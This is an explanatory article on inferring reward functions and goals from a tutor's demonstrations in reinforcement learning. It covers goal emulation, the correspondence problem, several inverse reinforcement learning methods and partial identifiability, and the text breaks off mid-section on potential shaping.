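# Inferring reward functions and goals from a tutor's demonstrations in reinforcement learning

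## What is a tutor's demonstration, and what is the task channel?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. A human designer usually writes the rule that determines the reward. Another way to specify a task is to demonstrate it. One agent, the tutor, carries out the task while another, the learner, watches and tries to work out what the tutor wanted done. Either may be a person or a machine. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions that the tutor produces and the learner observes, whether or not the tutor meant to teach.

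Suppose a tutor slides a red block along a table until it sits beside a blue one. The tutor may have wanted to put the two blocks together, to put the red block on that particular spot, or to clear the left side of the table. The tutor might also have been showing how to slide a block without tipping it, in which case its final position hardly matters. All of these goals fit the movement, but they have different implications for where the red block should go if someone moves the blue one.

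### States, actions, rewards and goals

A smaller table, with a single row of five cells numbered from the left, can illustrate the basic terms. The red block starts in cell 1 and the blue block in cell 5. A *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In this example, the state is the positions of the two blocks, so the tutor starts in state (1, 5). An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Here the agent can move the red block one cell left or right, or wait. A *transition* is a single step from one state, through an action, to the next state. For example, moving the red block right leads from (1, 5) to (2, 5). The tutor's demonstration consists of three transitions and ends in (4, 5). A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The tutor's policy might be to move right with probability 1 while the red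 block is in cells 1 to 3, and then to wait.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Let it pay 1 for the transition that brings the blocks side by side and 0 for every other, and let the episode end there. The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. *Discounting* shrinks the rewards that come later, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

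G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the tutor earns a return of 0.9² = 0.81 for three moves. A tutor who moves right, back left, then right three times takes five moves and earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Because of discounting, the shortest route earns the highest return. When chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises its expected return.

A *goal* is a condition that an agent tries to bring about and either meets or fails to meet, such as "red beside blue". *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) defines a goal as a list of statements that must all be true, for example, that a box of crackers is in storage or that a bowl is on the stove. Turning a goal into a reward function takes some care, because the function can reward behaviour that nobody intended. If the episode in the example continued after the blocks met, the best policy would be to keep pulling the red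 block away and pushing it back, collecting 1 each time.

Such slips matter because the reward fully determines what a standard reinforcement learning agent learns to do, as Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. (Autotelic agents set their own goals.) Designers also can't program an agent in advance for everything its users will expect of it. Demonstrations let ordinary users supply what the designer could not foresee, but the learner must then infer what the user wants. If the tutor wanted the blocks together and the learner concludes that the red block belongs in cell 4, further training only makes the learner faster at putting it there.

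### Copying the actions or pursuing the aim

A learner can copy what the tutor did without working out what the tutor wanted. *Behavioural cloning* does this with supervised learning, which trains a program on labelled examples. Each state in the demonstration is an example, the tutor's action in that state is its label, and the program fits a policy to these pairs. In the row of cells there are three pairs, all labelled "move right". None of them shows what to do when the blue block is in cell 3, and a cloned policy that keeps moving right will push the red block into the blue one.

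In *goal emulation*, the learner works out the tutor's goal and tries to reach it by its own means. A learner that has inferred the goal "red beside blue" stops after one move when the blue block is in cell 3. Sigaud and colleagues think this is closer to what natural learners do. They add that reinforcement learning can account for it through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

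The distinction predates its use in machine learning. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) recounts that researchers on animal cognition separate imitation, which adheres to the demonstrator's actions, from emulation, which focuses on their results. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes a well-known experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Kiraly in which 14-month-old infants did one or the other depending on the circumstances. The infants watched an adult bend over and switch on a light panel with her forehead. They used their foreheads too when her hands lay free on the table, but used their hands when she had wrapped herself in a cloth, hands included, as if cold. The usual interpretation is that the infants looked for a reason why the adult had chosen such an odd method, and did not copy it when they could attribute it to the cloth.

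However, children do not always discard the method. *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011) cites evidence of over-imitation, in which young children copy even steps that have no obvious bearing on the result. Williamson, Meltzoff and Markman also found that children copied an adult's exact technique more often if their own earlier attempt had been difficult. Psychologists disagree about how much understanding emulation takes. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, in the first accounts of emulation an observer could reproduce a result without grasping any goal behind it. The main evidence against these accounts is that 18-month-olds who see an adult try to do something and fail will complete the action, even though they have seen no result to copy.

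Sigaud and colleagues base part of their argument on Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, which observed 30 children aged three to five as a tutor helped them fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. The study recorded no instance of "blind matching", in which a child would replay the tutor's movements without understanding the goal. The children imitated only acts they could already perform fairly well. This is good evidence that tutored children use a demonstration for something other than replay, but weaker evidence about learning from demonstrations alone, because the tutor began with words and gave more help only when a child needed it, which left the children less to copy.

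Copying also works poorly when the tutor and learner want different things. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, people watched other agents choose between slot machines. Making the same choices as an agent works well for an observer who shares its tastes, but leaves an observer with opposite tastes with the outcomes they like least. An observer who knows the agent's tastes can still learn from its choices which machine pays out what.

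When robots don't grasp the purpose of a demonstration, the effect on their performance can be measured. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave robots a human video and then a scene that differed from it to varying degrees. In one example, a person makes tea with a tea bag. At the lowest level, the robot finds the same objects in the same places and can repeat the motion. At the next level, the tea bag is somewhere else, and then loose leaves replace it. At the highest level, there is only matcha powder, which the robot must mix instead of steeping. The robot isn't told how much its scene differs from the video.

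Four models ran on a real two-armed robot after training on paired human and robot episodes and ten further demonstrations of each test task. Human judges put their average success at 42, 42, 39 and 29 per cent from the lowest level to the highest. Zhou and colleagues take the last drop as the sign that current systems fail to infer intent. About two-thirds of it comes from one model, XSkill, which did best on the lower levels but fell from 56 to 29 per cent when the purpose called for a different method. Another model stayed at 33. The weaker models' scores had less room to fall, so the average is a poor measure of how well they inferred the purpose.

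### The correspondence problem

Behavioural cloning makes assumptions that rarely hold outside a simulation. It assumes that the learner observes the tutor's states and actions perfectly, and that the tutor's experience can go straight into the learner's memory, although the two see the scene from different places. As Sigaud and colleagues note, it also assumes that both have the same possible states and actions and that their actions have the same effects. A video of a person at work contains no motor commands, and a robot arm could not use a person's commands even if the video included them. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from states alone, gives the example of a wheeled robot that learns to navigate from a legged robot or a human.

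The *correspondence problem* is the problem of finding what, in the learner's own body and surroundings, counts as the same as what the tutor does. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* shows that it arises even between two people. If a woman raises her left arm, should someone facing her raise the left arm or, as in a mirror, the right? If she picks up a brush, must the other person use the same brush, or will another do? The answers become more abstract when the bodies are less similar. Dolphins that imitated human trainers moved their pectoral fins for the trainer's arms and their tail for the trainer's legs.

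Nehaniv and Dautenhahn also state the problem formally. A correspondence consists of a relation Φ between the learner's states and the tutor's, and a relation Ψ between sequences of the learner's actions and sequences of the tutor's. The two must satisfy one condition:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ,

where xs is the state that results when the learner starts in x and carries out s, and yt is the same for the tutor. In words, corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. The relation covers whole sequences because one agent may need several actions where the other needs one. If the learner in the block example has a gripper that can only lift and place, the tutor's three pushes correspond to one lift and one placement.

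The learner then divides the tutor's behaviour into k segments and looks for behaviour of its own that minimises the total dissimilarity, Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), where d is the chosen measure. If d ignores states, only the movements count and the result is mimicry. If d ignores actions, the learner can use any movements that take it through the right states, and with k = 1 only the final outcome matters. Goal emulation is another solution of this kind, with its own standard of success. The tutor's movement does not determine which d is right, so the learner with the block still cannot tell from it what to copy. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn leave the choice of d to an observer, who may be the tutor, the learner or a third party.

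A learner that pursues the goal avoids much of this difficulty because it need not match the tutor's movements, but some remains. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) reduces the influence of demonstrated transitions that a robot cannot reproduce because its physical capabilities differ from the tutor's. Agreement on where an object should go may also not be enough, because a gripper of a different shape may let the object slip on the way, as *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

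He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in *Demo-JEPA*, using two robot arms of different makes. Their system takes two frames of the tutor's video and the learner's current view, and predicts an encoded version of how the learner's own scene should look a little later. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result comes closest to that target. The system moves on to the next piece of the video only when the learner is close enough to the current target. In simulation, it succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts at tasks absent from its training, against 4 and 3 per cent for two rival methods. On familiar tasks, where the learner had already practised the movements, it did worse than both, with 31 per cent against 47 and 39. The planner failed on every task when it was given the tutor's future state directly, so the goal still had to be translated for the other arm.

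### The social channel and the task channel

Tutors seldom teach by movement alone. Sigaud and colleagues wrote their roadmap to bring together agents that set their own goals but usually learn in isolation, and agents that people can teach but that usually have no goals of their own. They used studies of children to make a checklist of what learners, tutors and the exchange between them contribute. In their description, the exchange has two channels, and both partners send and receive on each.

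| | Social channel | Task channel |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor sends | Instructions, feedback, gaze | Performing the task, or showing how it goes |
| Learner sends | Questions, signs of having understood | Imitating the tutor, or trying the task so that the tutor sees what it can do |

The tutor and learner switch between sending and receiving. A learner that attempts the task to get the tutor's feedback first sends on the task channel, then receives on the social channel. The task channel also carries behaviour not meant as a lesson. A tutor who tidies a table for its own sake while the learner watches is using the task channel, as is one who demonstrates on purpose, though people may act differently in the two cases.

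A tutor who says "Put the red block beside the blue one" tells the learner the goal directly, provided the learner knows the language. A movement reveals the goal only indirectly, because it also depends on the tutor's habits, the tutor's body and the layout of the table. This may be why the agents in the roadmap that set their own goals were taught in other ways. IMAGINE received descriptions of what it had just done, such as grasping a red rose, and could adopt them as goals. DECSTR turned sentences about blocks into arrangements to build. GANGSTR had a simulated tutor that picked an arrangement at the edge of what the agent had discovered, then one just beyond it. On the checklist of Sigaud and colleagues, all three lack the ability to learn by watching.

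To close that gap, Sigaud and colleagues suggested that methods for inferring a reward function from a tutor's behaviour could be extended to inferring a goal. They knew of a few first attempts, which described a demonstration's goal in words. They expected such work to help answer what they called a key question: what information does a tutor convey through the task channel? *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* had already considered teachers who show a means, a goal or both, and concluded that showing both is best for the learner, who can then copy the means, pursue the goal in another way, or do both.

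## How can a reward function be inferred from demonstrations?

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function from a tutor's behaviour. A researcher may want the reward function itself, for example to model the preferences of an animal or a poker opponent. Or the researcher may want an agent to act well, as in *apprenticeship learning*, and use the reward function only as a means to that. The aim affects how to judge a method, because some methods produce good behaviour from reward functions quite unlike the tutor's.

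The early methods assume that the learner already knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, but not the rewards. Suppose that two routes lead from a tutor's starting point to an exit. The short route takes 2 steps and crosses an orange tile, and the long route takes 4 steps and avoids it. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. The learner knows all this but not the additional penalty for crossing the tile. The tutor takes the long route.

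### Ng and Russell's linear programme

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. If the tutor in the example is optimal, the long route's penalty of 4 cannot exceed the short route's penalty of 2 + c, where c is the penalty for the tile, so c must be at least 2.

With many states, the same comparison yields one inequality for every state and every action that the tutor rejected. Write the unknown rewards as a vector r with one entry per state. Let P\* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the tutor's actions, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The *value* of a state is the expected return from there onwards. The values v under the tutor's policy satisfy v = r + γP\*v, which gives v = (I − γP\*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The tutor's action is at least as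 good as a in every state when

(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

Everything in this expression is known except r, so each inequality is linear.

But any reward that is the same in every state, including r = 0, satisfies all of these conditions. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the solutions. It uses the gap in value, in each state, between the tutor's action and the next best one. The method maximises the sum of these gaps minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, while keeping every reward between −r_max and r_max. Maximising the gaps favours rewards under which the tutor's choices were clearly right, and the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably, and its output is a single reward function.

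In the tile example, a weak penalty (λ below 1) raises the tile's cost to the maximum the designer allowed, because every increase makes the tutor's choice look better. A strong penalty lowers the cost to 2, the smallest value the inequalities permit. The demonstration doesn't favour either value, so the result depends on the designer's settings.

The method still does well when its assumptions hold. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rewrote it for a modern solver and tested it on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. They supplied the optimal action for every cell. The solver took 1.65 seconds, and the recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where random rewards would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered rewards chose the right action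 in 94 per cent of cells. Zhu and colleagues prefer this old formulation to most later ones because it is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This makes results easier to reproduce, which matters to neuroscientists who base further analyses on an inferred reward.

A real tutor rarely shows what to do in every cell. Ng and Russell also had a version for sampled trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this version replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features. Mistakes are harder to handle, because when a tutor's actions conflict with one another, r = 0 may be the only solution left, and the learner then learns nothing.

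### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the right reward function and set out to guarantee good behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of those features that it accumulates on average:

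μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return of a policy is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the tutor's totals does as well as the tutor without knowing w. The learner estimates the tutor's totals μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
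2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the tutor beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies. A person can pick one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average totals within ε of the tutor's.

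Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the tutor's reward function, and the tile example shows how it can meet this guarantee without doing so. Let the features count steps and tile crossings, and suppose now that the learner knows neither weight. The tutor's totals are (4, 0). If the learner starts with the short route, whose totals are (2, 1), the weights that best separate the two are proportional to (2, −1). These weights subtract 1 for crossing the tile but also add 2 for every step. The long route scores higher under them and its totals equal the tutor's, so the algorithm stops. The learner now behaves exactly like the tutor, but on a new map the same weights would make it take unnecessary steps because each step adds reward.

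They prove that the number of iterations grows only slightly faster than the number of features k, and that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the tutor's return with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is very cautious. For 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an error of 1 in a return that can reach 10, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations. In their driving simulator, which had 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single demonstration of two minutes for each driving style.

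One tutor drove to avoid collisions and another sought them out. The aggressive tutor had a collision total of 0.117, and the learner that watched it had 0.133. The careful tutor had a total of zero, and its learner had 0.0001. The inferred weight on collisions was positive for the aggressive style and negative for the careful one. It was also slightly positive for a third tutor, which stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, even though that tutor was indifferent to collisions. The learners' behaviour matched the tutors' well, but a person chose each final policy by inspection after 30 iterations, and there was no true reward function to score the result against.

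### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir dropped the search for a single answer. Their learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and updates it as the tutor acts. For this it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces actions. They assume that the tutor usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, and that bad errors are rarer than small ones. Let Q\*(s, a; R) be the expected return, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A *Boltzmann-rational* tutor chooses a with probability

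P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′; R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The coefficient β expresses how reliably the tutor picks the better action. At β = 0 the tutor chooses at random, and as β grows the tutor comes closer to always choosing the best. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy.

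Suppose the learner thinks the orange tile costs either 0 or 4, with even odds, and that β = 1. If the tile costs nothing, the short route returns −2 and the long one −4, so the tutor takes the long route with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. If the tile costs 4, the short route returns −6, and the probability of the long route is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), about 0.88. When the tutor does take the long route, Bayes' theorem gives

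P(tile costs 4 | long route) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second demonstration of the same kind raises this probability to 0.98. For a tutor with β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and one demonstration raises the learner's probability only from 0.5 to 0.55. The learner would need ten such demonstrations to reach 0.88. The same movement is stronger evidence when the tutor is more careful, so a learner that assumes the wrong β will be too sure or not sure enough.

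Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner minimises its expected loss by following the optimal policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Before any demonstration, the tile's average penalty is 2, and both routes have a total penalty of 4. After one demonstration from the careful tutor, the tile's average penalty is about 3.5, and the short route's total is 5.5. After one from the careless tutor, the tile's average is 2.2, which is just enough to make the learner prefer the long route.

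A real problem has too many candidate reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and computes the optimal policy for it. It then proposes a small change to the reward function and updates the policy if the change has made it suboptimal. It always accepts the change if the new reward function is more probable than the old one, and sometimes accepts it if the new one is less probable. After many steps, the average of the visited reward functions approximates the probability-weighted average the learner needs.

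The *prior*, the set of probabilities assigned to reward functions before any demonstration, lets a designer include knowledge about the task. A prior concentrated around zero is suitable if most states probably have no reward. For a task with a distinct goal, the prior should put most of its weight on very low and very high rewards. Ng and Russell's method is a special case of this approach. Given a complete, optimal policy and a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, the most probable reward function is the one their linear programme returns. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true rewards and the best achievable return. The simulated tutors in these tests were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps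 ahead.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the basic method of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation because it has to recompute the Q-values for each candidate reward function, perhaps thousands of times. The paper's algorithm, ValueWalk, instead samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them. This takes much less computation, because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows.

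### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method. Many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations, and nothing in the method says which to prefer. Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the tutor's feature totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy measures that spread, and maximising it avoids preferences for which the demonstrations give no evidence. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

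P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a path, f_ζ its feature totals, θ the reward weights and Z(θ) the sum of the numerator over all paths. This is Boltzmann rationality again with β = 1, applied to complete paths. In the tile example there is only one choice to make, so the two versions agree.

The action-level and path-level models differ when a route branches more than once. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B. If one goes directly to B and the other two share a first road that later forks, the action-level model gives the direct path a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter, while the path-level model gives each path a third. The action-level model can even make the best path less probable than a worse one, just because the best path passes through more junctions.

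To learn the weights, the method maximises the average log probability L(θ) of the demonstrated paths. Its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, has a simple form:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ,

with f̃ for the tutor's average feature totals and the sum taken over all paths. The learner compares the features that the tutor accumulated with those the current weights predict, and raises the weight of any feature that the tutor accumulated more of than predicted. Starting from a tile cost of 0, the model predicts a crossing with probability 0.88. The tutor never crosses, so the learner raises the cost. If the tutor did cross on 12 trips out of 100, the adjustment would stop at a cost of about 4. If every demonstration avoids the tile, the estimate rises without limit unless a prior or a penalty on large weights holds it back.

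Listing every path is impossible in a large network, so the algorithm makes two passes. The first works backwards from the end and adds up the exponentiated rewards that follow each action, which gives the probability of that action in each state. The second works forwards from the start and uses these probabilities to compute how often the learner would visit each state. The visits give the predicted feature totals, and the algorithm adjusts the weights and repeats. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no local maximum below the global one, so the search ends at the weights that maximise L.

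Ziebart and colleagues fitted the path-level model to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described a route by its types of road, speeds, lanes and turns. They tested the model on 7,403 trips kept out of training, giving it the start and destination of each. The route it rated most probable shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7 per cent for the better version of the action-level model and 72.4 per cent for a rule that picks the fastest route. The path-level model had a clearer advantage over the action-level model in the probabilities it gave to the drivers' routes, which were nearly three times as high on average (as a geometric mean).

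When outcomes were random, the model relied on an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on the tutor's behaviour. Ziebart's later work replaced this approximation with *causal entropy*, which counts only the uncertainty in the agent's choices, not the outcomes. The model was still linear in hand-designed features, and its algorithm needed a map of the whole environment.

### Adversarial methods

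Neural networks can learn their own features, but they make the inner step of IRL computationally demanding. Each change to the reward function requires another round of reinforcement learning to see what behaviour it produces. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner that only needs to act should recover a reward function at all.

Their answer uses the *occupancy measure* ρ, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. They prove that running maximum-causal-entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning on the result is the same as choosing the policy π that minimises

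−H(π) + ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E),

where H is the causal entropy, ρ_E is the tutor's occupancy measure and ψ\* is a measure of mismatch that depends on how the designer penalises complicated reward functions. Without any penalty, the learner matches the tutor's occupancy measure exactly. This is undesirable with a limited number of demonstrations, because the learner would then avoid every state and action that the tutor happened not to show.

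Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, uses a softer measure. One neural network, the discriminator D, tries to tell the tutor's state–action pairs from the learner's. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives its objective as

max E_tutor[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))],

so that D should be near 1 for the tutor's pairs and near 0 for the learner's. A second network is the learner's policy, which reinforcement learning trains to make its pairs look like the tutor's. The two networks improve in turn. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the two occupancy measures, with a bonus for entropy. GAIL needs no model of the environment, only the chance to practise in it. In Ho and Ermon's simulated physical control tasks, it trained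 better policies than earlier methods by a wide margin.

The drawback is that GAIL produces only a policy. When training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish learner from tutor, and it outputs 0.5 for everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward function remains at the end. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probabilities into it:

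D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)).

The learner first collects trajectories with its current policy. It trains the discriminator D to distinguish them from the demonstrations, which changes f, and then improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This reward simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so training favors a policy that achieves a high f while keeping its choices varied. D outputs 0.5 when exp(f) equals π(a | s), and f is then the logarithm of the tutor's action probabilities.

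Such an f still describes what to do in the training environment more than what the tutor wanted. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward function to keep, and h absorbs the part of f that reflects how promising each state is in this environment. g equals the true reward up to a constant if outcomes are certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a further technical condition. On ordinary imitation tasks AIRL did about as well as GAIL, and it did far better when Fu and colleagues changed the environment and trained a new policy on the learned reward. That is the advantage one would hope for from inferring a reward function, but it depends on restricting g to states. g(s) cannot express the reward function of a tutor who cares how much force an action takes.

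### Receding-horizon IRL

Copying a tutor's actions takes far less computation than inferring the tutor's aim and planning for it. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), treat the two as ends of a scale. Their learner assumes that the tutor looks only h steps ahead. Its Q-values follow from the recursion

Qʰ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVʰ⁻¹(s′)], with V⁰ = 0,

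where T is the probability of reaching s′ and V is the value of a state over the steps that remain. The method puts these Q-values into the Boltzmann formula and adjusts the parameters of the reward function by gradient ascent until the demonstrated actions are as probable as possible. For differentiability, V is an average of the Q-values weighted by the action probabilities, instead of their maximum. The learner then acts with the same short lookahead, replanning after every step.

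With an unlimited horizon, this is standard IRL. At h = 0 the learner cannot look ahead, so MacGlashan and Littman let the reward depend directly on the action, and the method becomes a form of imitation. At horizons in between, the reward function has to make up for the planning that the learner does not do. A learner that looks one step ahead cannot tell that the long route leads to the exit, so the reward function must give a reward for the first step along that route to reproduce the tutor's choice.

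MacGlashan and Littman compared several horizons with behavioural cloning, using an ordinary classifier for the latter. In the navigation task, a learner saw four demonstrations and then crossed a 30 × 30 grid to a blue cell, and its score was the number of obstacles it hit. In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The good demonstration included the rocking, while the poor one started high enough on the back slope not to need it. In the lunar-lander task, the learner saw two landings and then started either between their starting points or much further away. The score in the last two tasks was the number of steps to completion. Lower scores are better in all three tasks.

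| Test | Classifier | h = 0 | h = 1 | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first new start | 1 | failed | 2 | 2 (h = 6), 0 (h = 45) |
| Navigation, second new start | 4 | failed | 3 | 1 (h = 6), 0 (h = 45) |
| Navigation, goal moved | failed | failed | 2 | 1 (h = 6), 0 (h = 45) |
| Mountain car, good demonstration | 115 | 107 | 134 | 139 (h = 4) |
| Mountain car, poor demonstration | failed | failed | 147 | 141 (h = 4) |
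| Lunar lander, near start | 34 | failed | 184 | 188 (h = 3), 57 (h = 5) |
| Lunar lander, far start | failed | failed | 242 | 115 (h = 3), 72 (h = 5) |

The learner completed every test, even with only one step of lookahead. Most strikingly, it rocked the mountain car without ever having seen this done. In the poor demonstration, the car was slowest on the back slope, so the inferred reward was high there at low speeds. This made the learner reverse the car whenever it lost momentum, and from the back slope the car could do what the tutor had done. The classifier, which copied the tutor, did better where copying was enough. From the near start, it took 34 steps and almost exactly repeated one of the two demonstrated landings.

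Training takes longer with longer horizons, rising from 1.7 seconds at h = 1 to 29.5 seconds at h = 5 for the lunar lander. The experiments are small, with one or two demonstrations in two of the tasks and a handful of starting points. In the navigation task, the learner with h = 45 used different features from the rest, so its perfect score can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

The meaning of the inferred reward function changes along this scale. In the navigation task, the true reward function had scattered sharp peaks and troughs. At h = 6, the inferred one sloped smoothly towards the goal and was closer to the true value function than to the true rewards. It guides a short-sighted learner well, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the tutor cared about.

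In later work, *On The Effective Horizon Of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that a horizon shorter than the true one often improves results as well as saving computation. They explain that a shorter horizon limits the range of policies the learner can fit, which reduces overfitting when demonstrations are few. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) presents a different method with the same name. It matches the demonstrations over short stretches and joins the local solutions, so that IRL can handle noisy, continuous systems without a known model of how they behave. In a more recent variant, described in the documentation for econirl's *RHIP*, the learner plans in the maximum-entropy manner up to the horizon and assumes a deterministic planner beyond it. According to the documentation, the horizon changes the model of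 the tutor and does not by itself help to identify the reward.

### Tutors with several aims

All these methods infer the wrong reward function if the demonstrations come from tutors who want different things and the learner treats them as one tutor. Suppose half the demonstrations take the short route over the orange tile and half take the long route. Maximum-entropy IRL will infer a penalty of 2 for the tile, which makes both routes equally good. But if half the tutors don't mind the tile and the other half hate it, that penalty is wrong for all of them.

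A common remedy is to sort the demonstrations into clusters and infer a reward function for each. The learner starts with a guess at the reward functions, computes the probability that each one produced each demonstration, and then refits every reward function, giving more weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to it. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It can then assign a new demonstration to a cluster without starting again. If the learner is told how the aims differ, it may not need clusters. The taxi trips had thousands of different destinations, but Ziebart and colleagues supplied the destination of each trip and learned a single set of road preferences from all the trips.

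A single tutor can also change aims partway through a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake on a 48 × 48 grid chasing a reward that moves to a random cell each time the snake collects it. The snake may go left through a cell on one chase and right through it on the next, and no single reward function of the cells makes both moves optimal. Their version of Ng and Russell's method cuts the trajectory into segments, each with its own reward function, and requires the snake's actions to be optimal only among the states it visits within that segment. They told the program where to cut, but with a real tutor the learner would first have to detect when the aim changed.

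## Why do many reward functions fit the same demonstrations?

Even if the learner's behavioural model is correct and the learner has seen enough demonstrations to know the tutor's whole policy, several reward functions will usually still fit that policy. This is called *partial identifiability*. More demonstrations in the same environment cannot remove it, because the learner already knows the policy they would show.

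The simplest example is the all-zero reward function, which met all of Ng and Russell's conditions because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of demonstrations from an optimal tutor, in any number of environments, can rule it out. An algorithm also should not try to recognise every indifferent tutor, because an indifferent tutor may happen to act exactly like one with real preferences, and the algorithm would then wrongly judge the second tutor indifferent too. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward function only when the rewards are not all equal.

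A Boltzmann-rational tutor whose reward function is zero everywhere would choose all actions equally often. If a Boltzmann-rational tutor favours some actions over others, the learner can therefore reject the all-zero function, but more than one reward function still fits the demonstrations.

### Changes to the reward that behaviour does not reveal

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal tutor acts the same way whether its rewards are measured in dollars or cents.

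*Potential shaping* moves reward from one part of a path to another. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

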